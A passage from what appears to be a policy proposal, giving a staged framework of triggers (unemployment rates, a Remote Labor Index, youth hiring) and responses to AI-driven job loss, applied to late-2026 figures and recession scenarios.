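| 3. Prepare for job losses | Remote Labor Index; firms' AI use; hiring of people aged 22–25 into exposed jobs; productivity | Index above 25%; use in a fifth of firms; hiring below that for unexposed jobs for a year; productivity growth above 3% for a year. Any two are enough | Study the causes, modernise benefit systems and pass the laws for steps 4 and 5 |
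| 4. Support people without work | Each state's unemployment rate, as a three-month average | 6.5% for 13 extra weeks of benefits; 8% for 20; no look-back | Pay automatically with federal money, and stop when the rate has been below 6% for three months |
| 5. Respond to lasting displacement | Unemployment and output together | At least 8% unemployment, higher than a year earlier, with output growth above 4% | Limit the pace of displacement and begin longer-term income support |

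Amodei has suggested perhaps 60 to 90 days for the wait in step 2. Step 4 would have kept Arizona's extra benefits going in October 2011 and December 2020. It would also keep them going for years in a state with chronically high unemployment, which is expensive but seems right if people there can't find work. If a shutdown cancels a month's survey, the last reading stays in force, and the body can start step 4 early if benefit claims jump.

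In step 5, the adjusted rate should replace the ordinary one whenever a large subsidy or public jobs programme is running. Low unemployment must never be a reason to cancel or relax steps 1 and 2.

On the figures for late 2026, step 1 would already apply, because the unreleased models that found weaknesses in internet cryptography could plainly help a criminal. Step 3 would probably apply too, because the Remote Labor Index is above 25 percent and payroll records suggest that hiring of young people into exposed jobs has been weak for well over a year. The cause of that weakness is still disputed, but step 3 requires only studies and preparation, so a false alarm would do little harm. Step 2 would depend on an audit that nobody has yet published. Steps 4 and 5 would not apply nationally, because unemployment is 4.0 percent.

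A recession like that of 2007–09 would trigger step 4 in most states. Step 5 would stay off because output would be falling, so a banking crisis wouldn't lead the government to restrict AI. In the extreme scenario from Korinek and colleagues, unemployment would trigger steps 4 and 5 before 2030. Step 2 should have applied well before that, since self-improving AI is probably what would make the scenario possible.
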